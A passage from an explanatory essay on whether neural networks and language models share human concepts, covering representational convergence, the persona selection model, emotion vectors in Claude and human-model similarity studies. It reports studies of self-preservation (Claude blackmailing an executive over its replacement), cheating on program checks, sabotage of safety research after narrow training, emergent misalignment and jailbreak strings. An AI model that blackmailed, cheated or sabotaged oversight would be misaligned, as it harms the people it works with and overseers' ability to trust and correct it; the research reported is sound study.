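The agreement depended on the models' training data. Two models of very similar design differed considerably when one had trained on small molecules and the other on materials. Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the models molecules very unlike the materials that most of them had trained on. Nearly all the models then produced almost the same representation, but it contained little information, and at least one model predicted energy much less accurately. A high similarity score can therefore mean that the networks' representations all lack the same information.

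These results make it less likely that networks represent things alike only because their data all comes from human cameras. But people still chose the molecules and decided what the models should predict. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models sort molecules as chemists do.

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models in five simulated environments, with tasks such as navigating a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. Each world model received its visual input from an existing vision network, which stayed fixed. These vision networks had learned in different ways, for example by matching pictures with text or filling in missing parts of pictures.

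As training continued, most of the predicting networks increasingly represented the same situations as similar. This agreement usually dropped at the start of training and then recovered, so it was not simply carried over from the vision networks. Li and colleagues also used a small trained adapter to join the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another. Several of these combinations could still plan almost as well, so the two networks must have represented much of the same information in compatible ways.

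One predictor remained different from the rest. Its input came from a convolutional network, which scans a picture through small windows, whereas the other vision networks were transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. It was also the worst at pushing the block, succeeding 26 per cent of the time compared with 90 per cent for the best predictors, so it may have differed just because it was a weaker network. But in one maze it did as well as several of the others and still represented the situations differently. A learner's design can apparently keep it from converging with others, at least over the training length Li and colleagues tried.

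### From networks to brains

Even if all networks came to represent things alike, they might not represent them as humans do. Huh and colleagues expect that they will, because brains also have to extract the structure of the world from what we see and hear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests this expectation by treating brain activity as another record of the same reality, alongside pictures and text. If the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the common representation, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

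In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. A dimension is one way a network's activations vary, perhaps from natural things to manufactured ones. Some dimensions appeared in many networks, and these best matched human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on how closely it resembled the brain.

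This supports the inference from networks to people, because features that depended on the quirks of one network were less like the brain's. But ten dimensions are very few for everything a person can recognise. The scans measured blood flow, and each point combines the activity of many brain cells. The scans may therefore have picked up only the broad categories, which are also what vision networks and language models seem to share.

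Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what the shared dimensions are about. They gave 162 vision networks 22,248 pictures of everyday objects and reduced each network's similarities between the pictures to 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single network typically gave 0.84. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food. When people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, they could make sense of 96 per cent of the most widely shared dimensions.

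Networks with more of these shared dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of cells in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects (with a correlation of 0.74), and at predicting which of three objects people judge to be the odd one out. The macaque result is particularly useful because monkeys don't read captions or learn human names for things, so their brains' resemblance to the networks cannot come from language. It may still depend on the pictures, which people chose.

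### What the networks might be agreeing about

One explanation for these similarities is that the networks learned from similar data selected by people. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they studied were mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that they tested the networks on everyday objects. They found no consistent effect of a network's design, size or amount of training data. But a separate comparison of four networks suggests that the content of the data matters. A network trained only on faces had about half as much in common with other networks as those trained on many kinds of object. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that think like people, so networks might become human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

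None of these studies compared brains with networks trained on data that people had not selected. Until one does, the agreement between brains and networks is mainly a reason to expect that an AGI that learns from human data would share our broad visual categories.

The networks might also share a representation that no human has. Many online photographs are JPEGs, which are compressed in blocks of eight by eight pixels. This can leave faint seams between the blocks that people rarely notice. Networks trained on such photographs could all learn to detect the seams. They would then share a dimension that came from the file format and had no counterpart in human vision. Comparing the networks with one another would not reveal this difference from humans.

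Landau and Keren argue that researchers should therefore find out what the rest of the network uses a shared state for, and how that state contributes to success or failure at a task. Erasing the state and checking for mistakes, as in the subject-verb agreement test, would give better evidence than any similarity score. Mahner and colleagues measured only how much each dimension contributed to a network's overall arrangement of the pictures. Dimensions peculiar to one network contributed as much as the shared ones, and people could find no meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions. A network can therefore match the brain through its shared dimensions while much of the rest of its representation means nothing to us.

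## What models take over from human writing

Language models have a more direct route to human concepts than networks that learn from photographs, because they learn by predicting sentences that people wrote using those concepts. For example, only someone with a concept of shame would write "the dog looked ashamed", while a camera can record the dog's lowered head without one.

### Why predicting people takes human concepts

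The pretrained version of Claude completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic use the story to illustrate what predicting text requires. To continue it sensibly, a model has to keep track of what both people want and what Linda doesn't know.

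Representing a writer's feelings also helps a model predict text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one. Suppose half the letters a company receives come from angry customers, and the word "refund" appears in four out of five of those letters and in no others. A model that can't tell which customers are angry can only give "refund" a probability of 0.4 for every letter, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the word will appear. A model that can tell has an average uncertainty of 0.36 bits. Training rewards better predictions, so it favours the model that represents anger.

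A model that predicts what flat-earthers write has to represent both their belief that the Earth is flat and the fact that most other writers disagree. It doesn't need to share the belief, just as it doesn't need to be angry to predict an angry letter.

Post-training seems to leave most of these representations in place. Researchers can check this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few active "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as sarcasm. According to Marks and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually works on the post-trained version too. In one comparison, fewer than 1 per cent of the features were new, and these often had to do with an assistant's work, such as refusing requests.

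### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues built a theory of AI assistants on this reuse, which they call the persona selection model. It has four steps:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction.
2. Developers can get a basic assistant out of such a model by giving it the transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's lines. The model writes what such a character would probably say.
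3. Post-training changes what kind of character the Assistant is. Each training example is evidence about who would give that answer.
4. People who use the finished system are mostly dealing with this character, so its traits predict what the system will do.

*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains that post-training produces a range of possible Assistant characters, and that the conversation so far affects which one appears.

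The comparison with limb bones concerns the third step. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same basic bones because evolution adapted what a common ancestor already had. Marks and colleagues expect training to work similarly. A pretrained model can already simulate many kinds of people with many different goals, so turning one of them into a helpful assistant takes a smaller change than building an assistant from nothing. It also helps that developers mostly want answers that a knowledgeable and polite person might give. If this is right, assistants are connected to people in the way Sober's argument from common ancestry requires. But an inherited structure can end up doing a very different job. A whale, for example, can't pick anything up with its flippers.

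The idea that training examples are evidence about a character has a mathematical form, Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) = P(answer | character) × P(character) ÷ P(answer)

Suppose a model learns from programming answers that contain security holes nobody asked for. The invented numbers below illustrate how its expectations about the Assistant would change.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a hole to an answer | Probability after one example | Probability after five examples |
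|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 30% | 60% | 4% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 20% | 96% |

Of the three characters, a malicious programmer is the least likely at first but by far the most likely after five examples. If the user had asked for the security holes, all three would have supplied them about equally often, so the probabilities would have changed little. Marks and colleagues regard this as a rough picture of training and think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of it.

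### What narrow training does to a character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not make the models broadly malicious when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

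Anthropic found the same pattern when it trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks. Claude then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but this stopped when it was told to cheat in the training requests. The code was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, but what it implied about its author changed. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

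In a more benign experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. Another group trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

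These generalizations depend on what goes together in human life and writing. A learner that grouped its examples only by features of the code would have no reason to connect a security hole with world domination, but a villain might be interested in both. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the models have something like the human concept of a bad character and use it in cases unlike those they trained on.

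### Personas inside the network

Researchers have also looked for these characters in the activations. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, and compared their features with those of the original. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", affected the malice most. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a representation of bad people that the model already had.

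Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find a character trait in a model without searching through thousands of features. The researchers start with a description of a trait, such as being evil, and produce some answers that show it and some that don't. They average the model's activations over each group and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector is a list of numbers that can be added to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtracted to weaken it. In two small open models, adding the vectors for evil, flattery and making things up produced the corresponding behaviour.

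They then trained the models on data that caused bad traits as a side effect. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, made a model more evil, more flattering and less truthful. When the researchers added the vector for a trait throughout this kind of training, the model picked up much less of the trait, and this reduction lasted after they stopped adding the vector. They explain that a model already being pushed towards evil doesn't need to change its own weights in that direction to fit the data. If so, the vector captures a large part of what the training would otherwise have changed.

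Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations, which they called the Assistant Axis, that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful professionals. When the researchers pushed models toward the other end, the models seemed to lose their identity as AI assistants. Emotional conversations could also move models that way. The same axis was present before post-training, when it distinguished human characters who resembled an assistant from those who didn't.

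This is the most direct evidence for the limb-bone comparison, because the researchers found the structure in both the ancestor and the descendant. But post-training may also have added structure that wasn't inherited. The trait vectors are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose which traits to look for.

### How researchers found Claude's emotion concepts

The most detailed study of an inherited set of concepts is about emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. The researchers recorded Claude's activations as it processed the stories and averaged them for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from each of these averages and removed the main patterns that appeared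 in unemotional text, which left one vector for each emotion.

The direction along which the vectors differed most accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran roughly from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Psychologists had already collected people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. The correlation between these ratings and the vectors' positions along this direction was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. A second direction accounted for 15 per cent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which is how intense or agitated an emotion is. Pleasantness and arousal are the two main dimensions psychologists use to describe human emotions.

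Other models arrange emotions similarly. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's Gemma 2 and found correlations with pleasantness of 0.71 to 0.78. Three versions had only been pretrained, and the other three had also been trained as assistants. The assistant training hardly changed the arrangement, so the models must have learned it from text. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used Reddit comments written by people instead of stories written by a model. The arrangement matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of one model and 17 of the 32 layers of another.

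The match is closer for pleasantness than for arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's representations of 44,728 individual words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for pleasantness and 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because a word on its own doesn't show how agitated anyone is.

### Emotion concepts and word associations

A model doesn't have to be sophisticated to arrange emotions in a human-like way. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to recognise emotions with a much older technique. It gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each story by averaging the numbers for its words, ignoring their order. When the method scored two stories for a particular emotion, one about that emotion and one about another, it gave the right story the higher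 score 84 to 88 per cent of the time, although the stories never named the emotions. Shared words like "funeral" and "alone" are enough to group stories about grief.

Sofroniew and colleagues expected roughly this arrangement, and use it to check that their vectors represent emotion at all. Word associations alone are enough to match people's similarity judgements, so a match doesn't show that a model has a concept of grief that it applies to new situations.

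Some of the other experiments are harder to explain by word associations. In one, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. The researchers varied only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. The user sounded cheerful at either dose, but the vector for "terrified" was more active for the larger one. The difference appeared only in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

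The researchers also strengthened and weakened the vectors to see how the model's behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of Claude played an AI system at a company and learned from emails that it was about to be replaced. It also learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. With the vectors unchanged, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, while adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. Subtracting "calm" instead raised the rate to 66 per cent.

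In another test, Claude had to write programs to pass checks that no honest solution could pass. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent at the weakest setting of the "desperate" vector to about 70 per cent at the strongest. Adding the vector sometimes led Claude to cheat without expressing any desperation, so the vector does more than make the wording emotional.

The details also resemble human behaviour. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it rarer, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with. Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, and Claude expressed fewer moral doubts about it. Happiness and sadness both made blackmail rarer, so not every unpleasant emotion encourages it. These effects suggest that Claude's concept of anger includes how anger affects people's planning, as well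 as the words angry people use.

### Why these are not shown to be feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of an emotional person and caused by representations of emotion concepts. They don't conclude that Claude feels anything. A novelist can represent a character's terror well enough to decide what the character does next without being terrified, and the experiments don't rule out that Claude does the same.

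Some of the results are evidence against humanlike feelings. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, a fictional character and the Assistant, and the researchers found none that respond only to the Assistant's. The vectors also track the emotion most relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting state in Claude. They point out that a language model may not need one, since it can draw on earlier parts of the conversation whenever it writes a word.

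*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what neuroscientists know about emotions in animals and people. Human fear has no single, consistent pattern in the brain, whereas Claude has a stable vector for it. Fear also changes what people attend to, how fast they decide and what they want, but the paper finds no such broad changes in Claude. The lack of a human-like pattern is weak evidence against feelings in a machine, but counts against the idea that Claude has copied the mechanisms of human emotion along with the concept.

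Even the word "functional" may be too strong. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that the experiments don't show whether Claude is in a state that works like an unpleasant feeling, judges that something is bad, attributes a feeling to somebody, or plays a part. Any of these could change Claude's behaviour when researchers strengthen a vector. This uncertainty matters less for the question of concepts, since all four would require Claude to represent the emotion.

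Post-training did make vectors for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in the Assistant, and vectors for "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the pretrained and post-trained models with the same vectors, so they had to assume that the vectors meant the same thing in both. Hollowell's results make this assumption more plausible, because he calculated the vectors separately for each version of Gemma and found them arranged in almost the same way.

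### Mistakes that no person would make

Assistants also do things that are hard to imagine any human character doing. Some have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry", while solving much harder problems correctly. When Marks and colleagues asked a small version of Claude whether 3 + 5 = 8, it determined internally that this was correct but replied that it was incorrect, then apologized and changed its answer. Researchers can find strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests, although no such string would persuade a person.

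Marks and colleagues reply that these are failures to simulate the character properly. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right temperature. Similarly, the Assistant can't count the letters in "strawberry" if the model that writes its lines can't. They compare the contradiction about 3 + 5 to an actor's performance under conflicting stage directions, because the model seems to predict both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it will answer "no" to easy sums. They suggest that giving the model the nonsense strings is like getting the author drunk.

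Each reply is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour supports it, and odd behaviour is only a failed attempt at human-like behaviour, then no behaviour can count against it. One remedy is to test the model's abilities separately. If a model can't count letters whatever character it is playing, the Assistant's miscounting is no evidence either way. If it counts correctly as a schoolteacher and fails only as the Assistant, a lack of ability can't be the reason. The contradiction about 3 + 5 is therefore a problem for the theory, because the model had just produced the right answer. The theory's explanation assumes that the model has a habit of saying "no" to easy sums, but the main evidence for that habit is the kind of mistake it is supposed to explain.

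The theory is easier to test by its predictions about training, though even these can be loose. In the example of the three programmers, suppose that careless programmers add security holes as often as malicious ones do. The probability of malice then never rises above 10 per cent, however many examples the model is trained on. Somebody who knew only the theory could have explained a model that became careless about as easily as one that became malicious. The bird names are a better test, since few people today would use the old ones. Another good test is to change what a model's training text says about AI. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining text of some models, and descriptions of them behaving well to the text of others. The first group produced worse-behaved assistants and the second produced better-behaved ones. If the added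 text had made no difference, the result would have counted against the theory.

Marks and colleagues raise a further problem with the evidence from inside networks. Features that a model learned from human writing may be easier for people to interpret than features it learned later. In that case, researchers would find mostly inherited features even if the model had many others. The estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of features were new has the same weakness, because it includes only features the method can detect.

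### The character and the system that produces it

All of this evidence is about the Assistant, and a system can produce a human-like character without being human-like itself. We can discuss what Hamlet wants without supposing that the printing press wants anything. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, if anything, lies behind the character.

On one extreme view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. It would have its own goals, which may make no sense to us, and would play the Assistant only as long as that served them. On the opposite view, the model is like a computer's operating system, or the laws of physics in a simulated world. It would work out what the Assistant would do without having any goals, and any aims in its behaviour would belong to the characters it simulates.

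Post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would be deceiving people, even though Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question. A search of the activations for the human concept of lying might find nothing, because the model would be relying on a different category, roughly "questions to give to Bob", which neither character has.

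Marks and colleagues looked for evidence of which view is right. When they gave Claude a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a pretrained model would. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because a creature with its own goals should keep pursuing them when the format changes.

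Another experiment suggests the opposite. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude a task it likes if it lands heads, or a harmful one if it lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude continue it in the user's voice. Claude wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over fifty versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the better task, while its pretrained version gave the two results about equal chances. So the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes even when it is writing somebody else's words, which should not happen if the model is purely a simulator of text.

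Each view can still explain this. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. The model may also have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Changing the activations doesn't show which view is right either. Strengthening "desperate" shows that the model uses a human concept to work out what the Assistant does, but a shoggoth would also need that concept to play the Assistant convincingly.

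Researchers could distinguish the views if the system's own goals and the Assistant's led to different actions, but a shoggoth might hide the difference. Goals that don't come from human characters are certainly possible, since programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they accept that even more training by reward might weaken what models inherit from human writing.

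How much we can infer about the model from the Assistant's human-like concepts depends on which view is right. If the model is like an operating system, those concepts guide nearly everything it does in pursuit of a goal. If it is like a shoggoth, we can expect human concepts in the part that plays the Assistant, but the part that controls whether the model keeps playing the Assistant could use others.

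## How closely models' concepts match people's

Researchers can compare a model's concepts with people's by asking both the same questions, even without knowing what lies behind the Assistant. Most of these comparisons test whether models and people treat the same things as similar, which is the second of the four ways to be human-like.

### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Participants aren't told what to compare, so their choices show which properties matter to them. Whether people pair two objects can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early paper on the largest collection of human answers, points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but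 perhaps not if it is wine.

The collection covers 1,854 everyday objects, from aardvark to zucchini. They form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, which is far too many to ask about, so researchers collect answers for a small fraction and use an algorithm to estimate the rest. The algorithm gives every object a score on each of a number of dimensions. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. If xᵢ·xⱼ is the similarity of objects i and j, the probability that a participant pairs them and rejects k is

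P(i with j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) ÷ [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Here are some invented scores for the tomato and its companions.

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1, or 1.5. The table has nothing in common with either, so its similarity to each is 0. The probability that someone pairs the tomato with the milk is therefore 4.48 ÷ (4.48 + 1 + 1), or 69 per cent. If wine replaces the table, the similarity of milk and wine is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2, or 3, and the tomato has a similarity of 1.5 to each drink. The probability of pairing the milk with the wine is then 69 per cent, and that of pairing the tomato with the milk falls to 15 per cent.

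The algorithm starts with random scores and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It allows no negative scores and penalises large totals, so each object ends up with high scores on only a few dimensions. Researchers then look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and name the dimension accordingly, for example "food-related".

Random guessing would match a participant's choice one time in three. Even the best possible prediction falls well short of 100 per cent, because people disagree. If 90 per cent of people reject the same object from one set, the best prediction for that set is right 90 per cent of the time, but if they split 44, 28 and 28 per cent over another set, it is right only 44 per cent of the time. The average for these two sets is 67 per cent, which is also roughly the ceiling for the whole collection. A model that predicts 60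 per cent of people's choices is therefore about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

### What language models find alike

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put about 4.7 million of these questions to each of two models. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received written descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The same number of answers from 12,340 people already existed. The researchers ran the algorithm separately on each set of answers and kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number earlier work had found for people.

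The researchers first used the dimensions to predict choices that the algorithm had not seen. The predictions were right for 57 per cent of ChatGPT's choices, 63 per cent of Gemini's and 64 per cent of people's. Each set of dimensions came from the same system whose choices it predicted, so these figures show that the models chose in an orderly way, not that they chose as people do.

The comparison between dimensions is more informative. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with one of the human dimensions. This is a lenient standard, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the other. The broad categories matched better. The researchers used the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories, such as animals and tools, by placing each object in the category with the closest average scores. They got the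 right category 83 per cent of the time with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with the human ones, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

People's choices depended partly on whether things were red, white, tubular or round. ChatGPT had no dimensions for colour or shape, but it had separate ones for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini picked up some shapes from the pictures but had no dimension for any particular colour. It had a single dimension for insects, which combined parts of two human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting".

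Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Similarities based on Gemini's dimensions matched the brain activity about 85 per cent as well as those based on human judgements, and ChatGPT's about 60 per cent as well. Neither model had judged these photographs, so the researchers estimated the photographs' scores on the dimensions using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Some of the resemblance to the brain may therefore come from CLIP. But CLIP's own similarities matched the brain activity less well than Gemini's did, so CLIP can't explain the whole result.

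### The same choice for different reasons

Vision networks differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network cannot answer questions, so for each set of three pictures they found the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as its odd one out. They generated 20 million choices this way and looked for dimensions that could explain them.

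The network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55. Two experts then judged whether each dimension was about what things are or how they look, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are. More of the network's were about appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency. The tendency was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as pictures.

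Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. One of the network's dimensions looked like the human dimension for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Another resembled the human dimension for string but also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network chose the same object for different reasons. Given a dog, a wolf and a fire engine, for example, a person might reject the fire engine because it isn't an animal, and a network might reject it because it is red. Given a dog, a grey van and a red parrot, they would disagree, because the person would reject the van and the network would reject the parrot.

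A system's training data seems to affect how it differs from people. ChatGPT learned from text and relied less on appearance than people did, while VGG-16 learned from labelled photographs and relied on it more. Gemini learned from both and still relied less on appearance than people did. An AGI that learned from both might therefore still differ from people, though perhaps less than ChatGPT or VGG-16 did.

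### How the question affects the answer

The similarities between objects measured from a model's answers can differ from those measured from its activations. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, a small model that takes in pictures, using 48 of the objects. The similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on its activations correlated at only 0.42. The activations came from the part of the model that processes pictures, so the rest of the model, which had learned from text, may have made its answers more human-like. For Llama 3.1, which takes in only text, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

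Researchers used text-derived representations from a larger version of the previous Llama model to predict which picture people would reject. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that these predictions stayed below the human ceiling of about 68 per cent. Part of the shortfall could be because people were shown the pictures and the model was not.

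The way researchers question a model can also affect how closely its concepts appear to match people's. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring which things a language model treats as similar: asking it to list the features of each thing, to make choices among three things, or to rate the similarity of two. People's answers show much the same similarities whichever method is used. The similarities from the model's feature lists accounted for 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in people's similarities, depending on how the researchers had questioned the people. The range was 69 to 82 per cent for the model's choices among three things, but only 14 to 51 per cent for its direct ratings.

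The model's concepts seemed quite unlike ours when measured by direct ratings, but similar to ours when measured by feature lists. The model was an early one, and newer models may be more consistent. But if the similarities found in a model change with the task, there is more reason to doubt that it uses the same concept in each.

### Words in stories

People also have concepts of things other than objects. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) used 766 nouns and verbs from stories told in Mandarin. Twenty people and five language models rated each word on ten properties, such as how strongly it relates to movement, space or living things, and how emotionally negative or positive it is. The researchers then compared how the ten properties varied together across the words.

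The models' concepts matched people's more closely as estimated model size increased, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. But a model's size rank explained only 16 per cent of the variation in similarity. The ranking relied on outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. Larger models also tend to be newer, so better training could account for some of the improvement.

The researchers also recorded the brain activity of someone telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to the recordings. They used the word ratings to estimate which parts of the speaker's brain activity reflected each property, then used those estimates to predict the listeners' brain activity. The models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as people's ratings did. The results from the two sets of ratings were less similar in how each property contributed to the link between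 the speaker's and listeners' brains. They differed most for animacy, which is whether a word refers to something alive.

Another measure compared what the models' ratings explained with what the human ratings explained. The overlap was smallest for emotion ratings, and larger models did no better. This is compatible with the human-like arrangement of emotion concepts inside Claude, because that arrangement concerns emotions themselves, such as fear and joy, whereas these ratings concern how negative or positive ordinary words are.

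Hong and colleagues suggest that animacy helps listeners work out who is acting and what they want, and that people learn to do this partly by living among other people. This would explain why text alone does not fully convey animacy. But all the comparisons with listeners involve a single speaker, so some of the differences could be specific to that speaker.

### Idioms, sarcasm and slang

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 240 sentences whose meaning depends on more than the literal words, including idioms, jokes, sarcastic remarks and the slang of people born around 2000. They altered half of the sentences so that they lost their point, for example by changing "bite the bullet" to "eat the bullet". Four language models and 211 students rated the sentences on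 40 questions, such as how positive or sentimental they were.

The researchers compared people's and models' average ratings for each kind of sentence, such as idioms. They also compared how far apart the ratings placed each pair of sentences. GPT-4's overall correlation with people was 0.74 for the averages and 0.63 for the distances. For Mistral, a much smaller model, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.49. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, was an exception because its correlation was higher for the distances (0.49) than for the averages (0.31), but the correlation for the distances fell to 0.19 with slightly different instructions.

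Models' average ratings can match people's even when the distances between ratings do not. Suppose people rate "break a leg today" 9 out of 10 for positivity and "that's the last straw" 1 out of 10. A model that gives both idioms a 5 has the same average as people, even though its ratings don't distinguish good wishes from exasperation. Comparing the distances between ratings would reveal the mistake. Both measures use only the models' ratings, so neither shows how the models represent the sentences internally.

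Bollepally and colleagues also compared three versions of Google's Gemma, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The larger versions were not consistently more like people. From the 27-billion version to the 31-billion version, the correlation for distances rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm and from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang. For emotional sentences, it fell from 0.70 in the smallest version to 0.31 in the largest. This doesn't contradict the trend that Hong and colleagues found, since they tested different models on single words, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models become more human-like in every respect.

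The students were about 19 years old on average. Many older people would not know that "this food is gas" is a compliment, and would also have failed to match the students' ratings. So a model's failure with slang is weak evidence that its concepts are unlike human ones.

### What a missing body changes

People learn about flowers by looking at them, smelling them and picking them, while a language model learns about them mostly from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference on about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on 18 features. Seven were not directly connected with the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or abstract something is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and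 five were about movement, such as how much people use their hands or torso to deal with it.

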